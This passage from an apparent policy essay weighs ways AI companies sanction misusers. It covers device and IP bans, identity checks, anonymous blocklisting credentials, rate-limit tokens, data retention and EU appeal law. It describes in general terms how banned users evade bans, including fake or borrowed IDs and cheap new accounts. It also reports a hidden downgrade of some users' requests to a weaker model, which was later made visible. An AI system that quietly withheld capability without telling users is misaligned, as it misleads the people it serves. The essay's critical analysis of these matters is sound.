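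The two bits would suit this approach. One could mean "look more closely" and the other "a reviewer has cleared this phone", so a second-hand buyer would have to explain only once. The company could use the stored month to ignore old marks. It could also restrict a new account on a marked phone for a day or two during the review, much as Wikipedia does with network addresses.

An IP address deserves less weight than a mark on a phone, and the more people share the address, the less weight it deserves. A match on a home connection may be worth reviewing, but a match on an address with 2,000 users is close to worthless by itself. Banning that address would be very hard to justify unless an attack were in progress and the block lasted only until it stopped.

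### Requests without a personal device

None of this applies to a request that reaches an AI company through its API. When the student in the earlier example uses the tutoring app, OpenAI receives the request from the tutoring company's server. The tutoring company could mark the student's phone, but OpenAI sees only the server's address and perhaps a safety identifier. If OpenAI blocked that address, every student using the app would lose the tutor.

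Agents that run in the cloud are even less tied to a fixed device. An agent may work for ten minutes on a rented virtual machine that is then deleted, and the machine's address may pass to another customer the same afternoon. Blocking that address would not affect the person who sent the agent and could block a stranger. Addresses can still help link accounts, as they did in Anthropic's investigation, but the sanction has to apply to the account or organisation that sent the request, or to the end user's safety identifier.

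## Verified identity and anonymous credentials

A banned user can switch to another phone and internet connection, but their face and date of birth stay the same. If a company has checked the user's identity, it can recognise them on a new account.

An identity-based ban can catch a returning user only if the company has verified who is behind both the old account and the new one. A company that checked 5% of accounts at random would have checked both in only one case in 400. Real checks aren't random, but even a company that had checked half of the accounts it banned and a fifth of their replacements would recognise about one returning user in ten. To catch nearly all of them, it would have to ask nearly every user for proof of identity, including the harmless ones.

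### A passport and a selfie

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask a user to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during a routine check of the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the checks cover paying subscribers as well as free users.

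The user must photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card with a phone, and may also have to take a live selfie. The images go to Persona Identities, an outside company, which also collects a template of the face's geometry, according to Gadget Review. Software can compare such a template with another face.

Persona stores the images. Anthropic doesn't copy them, but its staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, though its help page doesn't specify the period. If the check fails because of a blurry photo or an expired document, the user can try again a few times and then ask Anthropic to review the case.

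To enforce a ban on a person, a company also needs an identifier it can compare with those of new users. A document number is precise, but it can change when the document is renewed, and a person's passport and driving licence have different numbers. A name and date of birth last longer but aren't unique. If 10,000 adults share a name and their ages are spread evenly over 60 years, each has about a 37% chance of sharing a date of birth with at least one of the others. Faces are harder to change, but comparing them with a long list produces false matches. With 100,000 banned people on file and one false match per million comparisons, nearly 10% of new users who had never been banned would match someone on the list.

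A company could reduce these mistakes by requiring two matches and having a person review them. It isn't clear whether Anthropic compares new users with banned ones. Anthropic says it runs the check to prevent abuse and enforce its policies, but it also promises to use the data only to confirm who users are.

### Identity as a way to earn access

An identity check can also give a user access that an ordinary account does not. OpenAI requires some organisations to verify themselves before using its latest models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests this helps OpenAI keep out developers from certain countries and tie each developer to one organisation. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year.

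The most developed example is OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, now called Daybreak. It began in February 2026 with an automated identity check. OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they defend computer systems (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

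An individual who wants OpenAI's trusted cyber access needs a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key (a small device that proves its holder is the one logging in) before they can start the identity check. It includes a government ID and a know-your-customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

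The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals of cybersecurity requests on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The stronger GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has the higher tier, Daybreak Red. To use the specialist model GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs separate approval and has to connect from an approved network address. OpenAI explains that neither applying nor passing an identity check is enough to get a specialist model, and that approval for Blue covers only the named person or service in a particular workspace or project.

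Requiring more than proof of identity is sensible because a passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do, and a fraudster can have a valid one. Verifying identity mainly makes it possible to withdraw approval in a way that lasts. An approved researcher who misuses the model can open a new account with another email address, but that account starts with the ordinary limits, and a new application under the same name should reveal the earlier misuse.

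Approval also gives a company a much milder sanction than a ban. OpenAI can withdraw a person's access to Daybreak without touching their ChatGPT account or chats. The security researcher would then get more refusals at work but could still use ChatGPT for everything else. The system also works without requiring identity documents from people who are content with an ordinary account.

Mistakes still happen in verification. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed Blue access from the affected accounts. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access. In general, its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so a researcher with a client waiting could lose the job without learning why.

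### The cost of showing a document

Stores of identity documents attract thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that an attack on an outside customer-support company may have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. Discord had collected the photos from users appealing decisions about their age. Three months earlier, a breach at the dating-safety app Tea exposed about 13,000 selfies and identity photos that women had submitted to verify their accounts.

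Using an outside company keeps the documents off the AI company's own systems, but it can put many services' documents in one place. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a finding that in US states with age-check laws, one provider serves over 60% of the websites that verify their visitors. That provider often asks for a face photo, a government ID and the website the person wants to visit. A leak that connected all three would be much worse than a leak of passwords, because people can't replace their faces.

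The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have identification that Anthropic rejects, such as expired documents, temporary paper ones and digital driving licences, so a refugee whose passport has expired or a person who has just lost their wallet can fail the check. If 1% of a service's 100 million harmless users lack an acceptable document, checking everyone would exclude a million of them.

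People who have identity documents may also have good reasons to hide their names. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might ask a chatbot what to take with her, and a man might describe symptoms he hasn't told his doctor about. Anthropic doesn't use verification data for training or marketing, but it may have to hand it over in response to a valid legal demand. Someone who pays by card has already given up much of their anonymity, so free users lose more of it to an ID check. When the Claude checks began, some users worried about how Anthropic might store and use their data, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stop asking sensitive questions after such a check.

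A determined misuser can sometimes pass an identity check with somebody else's identity or an invented one. In 2024, 404 Media reported that a website was selling images of fake identity documents for $15, and that one had passed the check at a cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic's demand for a physical document and possibly a live selfie should stop some of these fakes. But *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, recommends that institutions reconsider how far they trust selfie checks, because AI can help people fake them.

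Genuine documents are harder to deal with. If a user's cousin agrees to verify the account, every part of the check can work correctly and still approve the wrong user, and the cousin would receive the ban. If such help costs $100, the price of a dangerous answer in the earlier example would rise from 92 cents to about $1,145. That would deter many people, but not a criminal group with a budget.

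### How BLAC blocks someone it can't name

A company can also use anonymous credentials to ban people without learning who they are. An anonymous credential is cryptographic data that lets its holder prove a fact, such as not being banned, without revealing anything else. *BLAC* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2010) describes the first such system that didn't rely on a trusted party able to unmask users.

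Suppose an AI company adopts BLAC and the post office issues the credentials. At registration, the post office checks a user's passport and makes sure they don't already have a credential. It then certifies a new one containing a secret number, x, which the user's phone stores and the post office never sees.

Each time the user opens a chat, the phone creates a ticket. It picks a random string s, combines it with the company's identifier sid, and runs both through a hash function H, which turns them into an unpredictable value. It then raises that value to the power x:

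t = H(s, sid)ˣ

The ticket consists of s and t. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the company that the secret in the ticket belongs to a valid credential and reveals nothing more.

A small example shows how the ticket can hide its owner. Suppose the user's secret is 3 and every result is the remainder after division by 23. On Monday the hash is 5, and 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. On Tuesday the hash is 7, and 7³ is 343, which leaves 21. The company receives 5 and 10 on Monday, then 7 and 21 on Tuesday. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret and link the two tickets. BLAC's secrets have about 10⁴⁸ possible values, and no known method could find the right one in a useful time.

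The company saves Monday's ticket with Monday's chat. A week later, a reviewer decides the user was planning a poisoning, and the company adds the ticket to its blocklist. The company still doesn't know who the user is and can't find their other chats.

On the next visit, the phone downloads the blocklist and tries its own secret on every entry. For Monday's ticket, it calculates 5³, gets 10 and finds a match, so it disconnects. Another user, whose secret is 4, gets 5⁴ = 625, which leaves a remainder of 4. That doesn't match, so their phone can prove the ticket isn't theirs and open a chat. The blocked user can't produce that proof, even with a modified app. The company learns only that it has turned away somebody on the list.

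BLAC also supports strikes. The company can set a limit and admit anyone with fewer tickets than that on the list, so with a limit of three, a user would keep access after two violations. The company can also remove a ticket at any time, which makes cooldowns possible. Tsang and colleagues suggest a cooldown of a week for bad language and a month for posting copyrighted material.

The post office knows who has a credential but not which services they use. The AI company knows what the user typed and that they passed the check. Even if the two compared their records, they couldn't learn the user's name from the tickets alone, so the user doesn't have to trust either of them to keep a secret. The user still has to trust the software on their phone, hide their network address, and avoid typing their name into the chat. The company has to trust the post office not to give anyone a second credential.

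This level of privacy conflicts with other AI safeguards. *Magnet* and safety notes work only if the company can tell that two sessions belong to the same person. Users would also lose chat histories and memory unless their phones stored them. BLAC would suit a separate anonymous mode for sensitive questions better than a whole chatbot.

### What a long blocklist costs

The phone has to test every entry, so the work grows in proportion to the list's length. On a desktop computer of the time, Tsang and colleagues measured a total delay of 0.06 seconds with an empty list and 1.19 seconds with 400 entries. Each entry also added about 0.27 kilobytes of data.

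If a blocklist had one ticket for each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, and the time and data needed kept growing at the same rate, opening a single chat would take about nine hours and three gigabytes. With computers ten times as fast, it would still take nearly an hour.

Nymble, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, is much faster but requires more trust. It uses two managers. The first sees the user's network address and issues a pseudonym. The second sees the pseudonym and the website the user wants to visit, and issues a supply of one-time tickets. When a website complains about a ticket, the second manager gives it enough information to recognise that user's later tickets, but not their earlier ones. *Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) reports that a server could check a ticket against 500 entries in under a millisecond.

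If Nymble's two managers collude, they can work out who visited which site. Nymble's blocks end when its time window does, typically after a day, partly because network addresses pass from one person to another, so Nymble suits a short cooldown. It also has the usual problem with shared addresses, although the design could use another scarce resource instead of addresses.

Later schemes need less computation without adding a trusted manager. In *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021), the server's work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so making the list a thousand times longer adds a fixed amount of work. Removing an entry is still awkward because, according to *ShadowBlock* (2025), a single removal in SNARKBlock forces all remaining users to create new proofs. That would be a serious weakness for a company like Anthropic, which reversed about 230 bans a day in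 the first half of 2026.

*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) keeps a record of the user's reputation and any bans on the user's own device, with proofs that prevent the user from altering it. When the user posts something, the service receives a way to change that record later, even if the user has left. At each login, the user has to prove that they have recently collected any changes. This allows temporary bans, probation and lower limits for people with a poor record. The server's check takes less than four milliseconds, and the user's device needs less than a second in realistic conditions. If "recently" means within 24 hours, a banned user may have up to a day before the ban takes effect. That delay would be acceptable for spam but too long if someone is close to getting a dangerous answer.

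### A limit without a blocklist

A company can avoid judging users by limiting how much each of them can do. Privacy Pass, an internet standard, does this with single-use tokens. The user's device creates a random string and disguises it, and an issuer signs it without seeing it. The device then removes the disguise and presents the token to a website. The website can check that the signature is genuine and that the token hasn't been used before, but it can't tell who received it.

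If an issuer gives each person 100 tokens an hour and each request uses one, nobody can make more than 100 requests an hour. This limit doesn't require a growing blocklist, and no harmless user loses access because a detector misclassified a question. But the system can't connect a user's misconduct to their later requests. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that a website can reject an offending request, but the user can continue with their remaining tokens.

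A cap helps most when a model already refuses reliably. If the model refuses 97% of the time, a user needs 23 attempts for an even chance of an answer and could make them all in the first hour. At 99.9%, the user needs 693 attempts, which would take about five weeks under a limit of 20 requests a day. But that limit would also interrupt many harmless people in the middle of their work.

Cloudflare already uses Privacy Pass tokens for services it helps to run for Apple and Microsoft that hide a user's network address from websites. Two newer designs were still at an early stage of standardisation in October 2025. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials let a device produce many single-use tokens from one credential. Anonymous Credit Tokens work more like a prepaid card, because the server reissues the credential with a lower balance after each use.

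Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* describes a way to revoke credit tokens by setting their value to zero. A server could also decline to reissue the credential, but it would have to detect the misuse while the user was still connected, and many reviews happen days later. For the other design, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard for automated programs, states that it doesn't support lists of blocked users.

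Cloudflare also describes a use in which the AI company vouches for its own users. A person's AI agent might order a pizza through a restaurant's website. If the AI company gives each user a limited number of tokens, the restaurant can slow down an agent that makes too many requests without blocking other users' agents, and it never learns who ordered the pizza.

### One credential for each person

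Personhood credentials are a middle option between an identity check and a single-use token. Adler and colleagues' definition requires that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential and that the holder appear at each service under a different pseudonym. Services can't link those pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help.

A person's pseudonym for any one service stays the same, so an AI company could allow one account per pseudonym. If the company banned that account, the person couldn't use the same credential to open another. Unlike BLAC, this would let the company keep a chat history, count strikes and link a user's sessions. The company wouldn't know the user's name unless the user revealed it in a chat.

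| Method | What the AI company learns | Can it keep out a banned person? | Can it join up one user's sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie | The person's identity, directly or through a contractor | Yes, if it checks every new account | Yes |
| BLAC | That the visitor has a valid credential and isn't on the blocklist | Yes | No |
| Nymble | That the visitor has a valid ticket and isn't on the blocklist | Until the time window ends | Only after a complaint, and only until the window ends |
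| Single-use tokens | That the visitor hasn't used up their allowance | No | No |
| Personhood credential | A pseudonym used only with that company | Yes, for each issuer | Yes |

Some systems for verifying identity or issuing anonymous credentials already exist or are close. World, which scans people's irises, says it has verified about 18 million people. The European Union is requiring every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, with data that uniquely identifies the holder within that state. In April 2026, the European Commission urged member states to offer an age-check app by the end of the year. The app lets people prove they are old enough without showing the website a document.

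The EU wallet isn't yet a personhood credential. Porcelli says that websites could link a person's ordinary wallet presentations, and that from 24 December 2026 any site asking for them will have to register. Porcelli therefore proposes placing an issuer between the wallet and the websites, which would check the wallet once and hand out anonymous tokens. A site could then limit how many visitors one person can pose as, but it couldn't ban a particular person, because the tokens carry no pseudonym. The limit also depends on a wallet feature that nobody can use yet.

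Mozilla's *PACT* proposes anonymous credentials for web browsers, based on something a person already has, such as a subscription or phone number, to avoid a new identity check. Porcelli objects that an attacker pays no more for these than anyone else does. If a phone verification sells for 8 cents, a credential based on one won't keep a banned user away for long.

### What happens to people who can't start again

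All of these schemes still need someone to check that nobody registers twice. They hide the user's identity from the AI company, but in most cases an issuer has to verify that identity first. People without identity documents are no better off if the issuer accepts only passports.

Adler and colleagues reply that a service can accept credentials from several issuers, each requiring a different kind of proof. A state might use tax numbers, and another issuer might rely on people vouching for one another. This would exclude fewer people and prevent any one issuer from controlling access, but it would weaken bans, because someone with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts. If a model refuses 97% of dangerous requests and each account is banned after three refusals, that person's chance of getting a dangerous answer would rise from 9% with one account to 37% with five. Their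 attempts would still be limited, unlike those of someone who can keep buying new accounts for eight cents each.

People can also lend or sell credentials. Porcelli notes that users of Idena, an earlier system that tested whether its members were human, rented theirs out. Supporters argue that a misuser would have to find a new person for every credential, which is much slower than creating email addresses, though they don't claim to prevent lending and selling entirely. A lender also risks losing their own access. That deterrent is weakest for people who need the money and don't expect to use the service, so a market in credentials would probably shift bans onto poor people.

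A banned user could also try to escape the ban by claiming to have lost their credential and asking for a new one. Tsang and colleagues suggest first giving the person a temporary credential whose uses the service can link to each other, then a new anonymous one. People who keep losing credentials would have to wait longer for the anonymous one. A user banned for life could still escape the ban by waiting, unless the new credential carried the old secret.

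The most serious objection to banning people rather than accounts is that mistakes do more harm. Today, a wrongly banned user can often open another account, whether or not the rules allow it, but a ban on the person prevents this. In the earlier example of a three-stage review, 14 of the 75 people left at the end were harmless. Losing an account would be unpleasant for them, but losing the service for life could affect their education or work for decades. A company should therefore need better evidence to ban a person than to ban an account, and someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should hear the appeal.

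Anonymity doesn't have to prevent an appeal. A BLAC user can prove that a ticket on the blocklist is theirs without giving a name, so the novelist could identify the disputed chat and explain that the poisoner was a character. If she won, the company would remove the ticket. The proponents' best answer to the fear of lifelong bans is that BLAC can remove entries and zk-promises can give a ban an end date, though companies would still have to choose to use these features.

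### When one company's ban reaches another

Some companies already share information about people they have removed. In 2021, Uber and Lyft agreed to exchange the names of drivers either company had banned in the United States for sexual assault or fatal physical assault. A background-check company manages the data. In 2023, a group of technology companies launched Lantern, a program for sharing clues, such as email addresses and usernames, about accounts involved in the sexual exploitation of children. A company that receives a clue is supposed to investigate the account under its own rules before acting.

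OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have announced a shared list of banned users. Such a list would make it harder for a banned user to move to another company's model, though it wouldn't stop them from using open-weight models. It would also spread one company's mistaken bans to the others. Suppose five AI companies each wrongly ban one harmless user in 1,000. A harmless person who uses all five has about a 0.5% chance of being banned by at least one of them, and with a shared list that ban would lock them out of all five.

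The companies' rules also differ. Anthropic bans people for opening accounts in countries it doesn't serve, which is no reason for another company to refuse them. Uber and Lyft sensibly limited their sharing to the most serious cases. AI companies could do the same for confirmed plans to kill people or build biological weapons, and each could look at the evidence before deciding whether to refuse someone. That evidence would often include private conversations, so sharing it would be much more intrusive than sharing a driver's name.

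Anonymous credentials can let one company enforce another's ban without learning the user's name. In BLAC, leaving the company's identifier out of the ticket, so that t = H(s)ˣ, is enough to make a ticket from one service work on another's blocklist. SNARKBlock, by Rosenberg and colleagues, is also designed for blocking across platforms, and *Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging* (Soler, Dafonte and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to messaging groups.

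Shared tickets can still disclose which services a person has used. In an example from Tsang and colleagues, Wikipedia imports only YouTube's blocklist, so a visitor who fails the check must have used YouTube. That is fairly harmless, but the same inference would be much more revealing if the list came from a chatbot for people with suicidal thoughts.

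## What is kept on file and how a sanction is contested

Every sanction that outlasts a conversation needs a record. Most people want companies to keep as little about them as possible, but the stored chat may be the only evidence in favour of a user who appeals against a ban.

### What each scope requires

To count strikes, a company has to know the account, the rule, the date and when the strike expires. It can count them without keeping the conversation, but then nobody can check later whether the user deserved the strike.

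| What the company wants to do | The least it has to store | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse within one conversation | The chat itself | That chat |
| Count strikes on an account | Account, rule, date and expiry | That the company thought the user broke a rule |
| Add up behaviour across sessions | Flagged transcripts, or marks drawn from them | What the user asked about over months |
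| Recognise a device or connection | A mark on the phone, a device identifier or an IP address | Which devices and connections the user shares with others |
| Recognise a person | A name, document number or face template | Who the user is, next to an accusation |

Identity data is the most dangerous to keep on file, as the leaks at Discord and Tea showed. Anonymous credentials can replace a user's name with a token that doesn't reveal who they are.

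### How long companies keep it

OpenAI and Anthropic keep much more than these minimums. Both store an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, then normally remove it from their systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The periods for businesses come from OpenAI's API documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

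| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Until deleted, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans |
| Business requests through the API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged chat | No fixed period | Up to two years |
| Safety score from an automated classifier | No fixed period | Up to seven years for a flagged chat |

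OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for longer than 30 days if it has a security or legal reason, and it publishes no limit on how much longer. Anthropic publishes a two-year limit, but an automated flag is enough to start that period, even if no one has confirmed a violation. If Anthropic's classifiers were no more accurate than the detector in the first base-rate example, it could keep chats from 11 harmless people for every harmful one.

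Keeping classifier scores for seven years but the flagged text for only two is harder to defend. If a classifier flags the novelist's murder scene, Anthropic may delete the scene after two years and keep the score for another five. If the score counts against her in the fourth year, neither she nor a reviewer can reread the scene to see that it was fiction. If Anthropic wants old scores only to study its classifiers, it could detach them from her account.

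Keeping flagged chats longer than others also makes the file one-sided. If the novelist explained her plot in an earlier chat and has since deleted that chat, the file contains the murder scene without the explanation.

### Police and courts

Governments, as well as company reviewers, may read a stored chat. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for non-content data, and 28 emergency requests. These figures don't show how often OpenAI handed over data.

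A court can also override a promise to delete. In 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have erased. OpenAI's deletion policy had always made an exception for legal requirements. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI confirmed it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. Some users were furious, as the lawsuit had nothing to do with their conduct. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but a future lawsuit could produce a similar order.

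The order didn't apply to business customers with zero data retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored copies of their prompts to preserve.

### Customers who were promised that nothing would be kept

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want agreements that the company will discard each session immediately, but a monitor can't then link one session to another. Anthropic chose monitoring over immediate deletion on 9 June 2026, when it began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable family of models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists espionage and data extortion among the threats that prompted the rule.

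By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many regulated businesses still found this difficult to accept. On 19 August, OpenAI presented an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing it with early customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which prompts and answers stay in storage the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across them. If a pattern is found, OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.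 The scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Anthropic announced something similar in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and that flags will go to the customer's staff. Eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention until the system is ready.

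Both designs still keep a file, but the customer holds it. This protects the customer's secrets but changes how an appeal works. If OpenAI's system wrongly flags a bank analyst, nobody at OpenAI can read the analyst's prompts to find the mistake. The bank has to decide whether clearing its employee is worth disclosing confidential work. Under Anthropic's design, the bank's own staff can read the prompts and judge the flag. That works well if a thief has stolen an employee's login, but badly if the customer itself is misusing the system. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a flag.

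Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI may withdraw it from specific customers for particular models after written notice. It can then store their content in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can let staff read content that its classifiers flag. It keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse whatever the contract says.

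### What European data protection law adds

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for a stated purpose, may not reuse it for an incompatible one, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed time limit, so keeping a safety score for seven years isn't automatically unlawful, but Anthropic needs a purpose that requires keeping it that long. Predicting what a user will do next is a weak justification, because old alarms are poor evidence about the present. The rule on reuse matters most for device data, because a company that collects it only to catch account thieves can't assume that it may also use it to ban people.

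Under the GDPR, users can ask for a copy of their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. This right should extend to strikes, scores and safety notes, though a company can withhold details that would harm someone else's rights. Users can also have inaccurate data corrected. A note about suicidal thoughts is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

A data request may not explain a ban. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, nextfav describes losing a paid account with years of conversations and tools built for clients. nextfav writes that OpenAI rejected the appeals without giving a reason, that a GDPR request didn't produce one either, and that OpenAI finally said it would consider no further appeals. The post gives only one side, and nextfav may have broken a rule without knowing it. Even a complete response to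 a data request could be a list of dates and scores that leaves the reason unclear.

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions gives users a stronger claim. People have a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Losing access to a chatbot is probably significant enough for a programmer whose income depends on it, but may not be for someone who uses it for recipes.

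A company can't escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. An AI company whose reviewers see only a list of marks and confirm nearly all of them could have the same problem. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily.

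### Which chatbots the Digital Services Act covers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with bans more directly, but its duties depend on the type of service. A hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, generally has to give a statement of reasons when it suspends someone because of information they provided. The statement includes the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. The European Commission applies this duty to all hosting services.

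An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' content to the public. It must let users complain for free for at least six months, and it can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions aren't binding. A platform has to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. This duty is a minimum, so it doesn't prevent a company from banning someone permanently under its own terms.

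Chatbots don't fit these categories neatly. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model isn't a hosting service, because the model, not the user, writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that ChatGPT also stores what users type, and that people rely on this when they return to an old conversation. Their reply is convincing for bans, which are usually based on what the user typed. But they accept that private chats don't reach the public, and they count ChatGPT as an online platform mainly because users can publish custom versions of it, called GPTs. On that reading, someone banned over a private chat is owed reasons for the ban, but their right to the platform complaint procedure is doubtful.

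Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (February 2026) states that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA but doesn't list them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers more, including ChatGPT's chat interface, its search function and the catalogue of GPTs. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain" decisions through the DSA's complaint procedure. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figures include people who never lost access.

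On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to the end of September.

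From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the serious risks its service creates, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. But the rules on complaints and prior warnings apply to online platforms, not search engines, so ChatGPT's DSA designation by itself gives a banned user no new right of appeal. The designation may still help indirectly. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the risk assessment could extend to the chat function as a related system. Auditors could then ask how often OpenAI bans people by mistake, a figure that no AI company publishes.

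### Claude Fable 5's silent downgrades

Users can contest an action against them only if they know about it. A refusal is obvious, and a ban is even more so. Users can't see a risk score until it changes something, and they may not notice a switch to a weaker model even after it happens, because they still get an answer.

Anthropic tried such a switch with Claude Fable 5. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the model's 319-page safety document disclosed a safeguard that sent some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic changed course one day after the release. Users would see when a flagged request fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for any refusal. A spokesperson apologised and said the company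 had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. It says its terms forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, and that it doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States. People can still dispute whether the company should restrict such work, but researchers can now see when their work is restricted and use another tool.

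The original disclosure wasn't enough because it revealed that some requests get a weaker model, but not which ones. Suppose Fable 5 fails 20% of a researcher's tasks and the weaker model fails 40%. A researcher who sees four failures in ten tasks might suspect a downgrade, but Fable 5 would fail at least that many about 12% of the time. If one researcher in 1,000 is downgraded, about 120 of the others will have the same reason for suspicion. When downgrades are hidden, researchers can therefore mistake ordinary bad luck for a sanction, and the company can't easily reassure anyone.

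The one real advantage of secrecy is that a fraudster who doesn't know a company has detected him has no reason to open another account. That may justify a few days' silence while investigators trace a criminal group, but it's a poor reason to hide a standing restriction from every researcher whose work happens to trigger it.

### Why companies explain so little

The usual argument against explaining a ban is that it teaches offenders what to avoid. If a company tells a fraudster which message gave him away, his next account will probably last longer. Users reply that they can't contest an accusation they haven't heard. A nurse banned for asking about overdoses can explain why she asks, but only if she knows that those questions led to the ban.

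A notice can tell the nurse what she or he needs to know, which is the rule the company applied, the conversation it relied on and whether a person reviewed it. It can leave out the detector's threshold and the signals it uses, which the fraudster would most like to know. The fraudster may still learn something from the date of the conversation, but he already knows from the ban that he was caught.

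The law allows this compromise. The DSA exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from the duty to give reasons. But in the Uber case, the Amsterdam court rejected the company's claim that trade secrets justified withholding an explanation, because the effect on the drivers was disproportionate.

There is also some evidence that explanations improve behaviour. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) that Reddit users who got an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have a later post removed. Moderators chose when to explain, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result is also weak evidence about professional fraudsters, but it suggests that withholding an explanation misses a chance to correct people who didn't understand the rule.

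### Notice, expiry and review for wider scopes

The table sets out a reasonable minimum for each scope, which no law requires in full.

| Scope | Notice | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | That the block covers only this chat | When the chat ends | The user can explain or start again |
| Safety note or risk score | That such records exist, with access on request unless it would be dangerous | Weeks or months from the original event | Correction removes the record from what the model or monitor uses |
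| Account | The rule, the conversation, the length and any automation | A set end for most suspensions and strikes | A person reads the surrounding chats |
| Device or network | That the block concerns the device or connection | Days for an address, months for a phone | A quick route for relatives and second-hand buyers |
| Person | Full reasons, and the evidence where safe | A fixed date for reconsideration | Someone who took no part in the decision |

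The company should also keep the evidence, including any harmless chats that help explain the flagged one, for as long as the user can appeal. After that, it should delete the score when it deletes the text.

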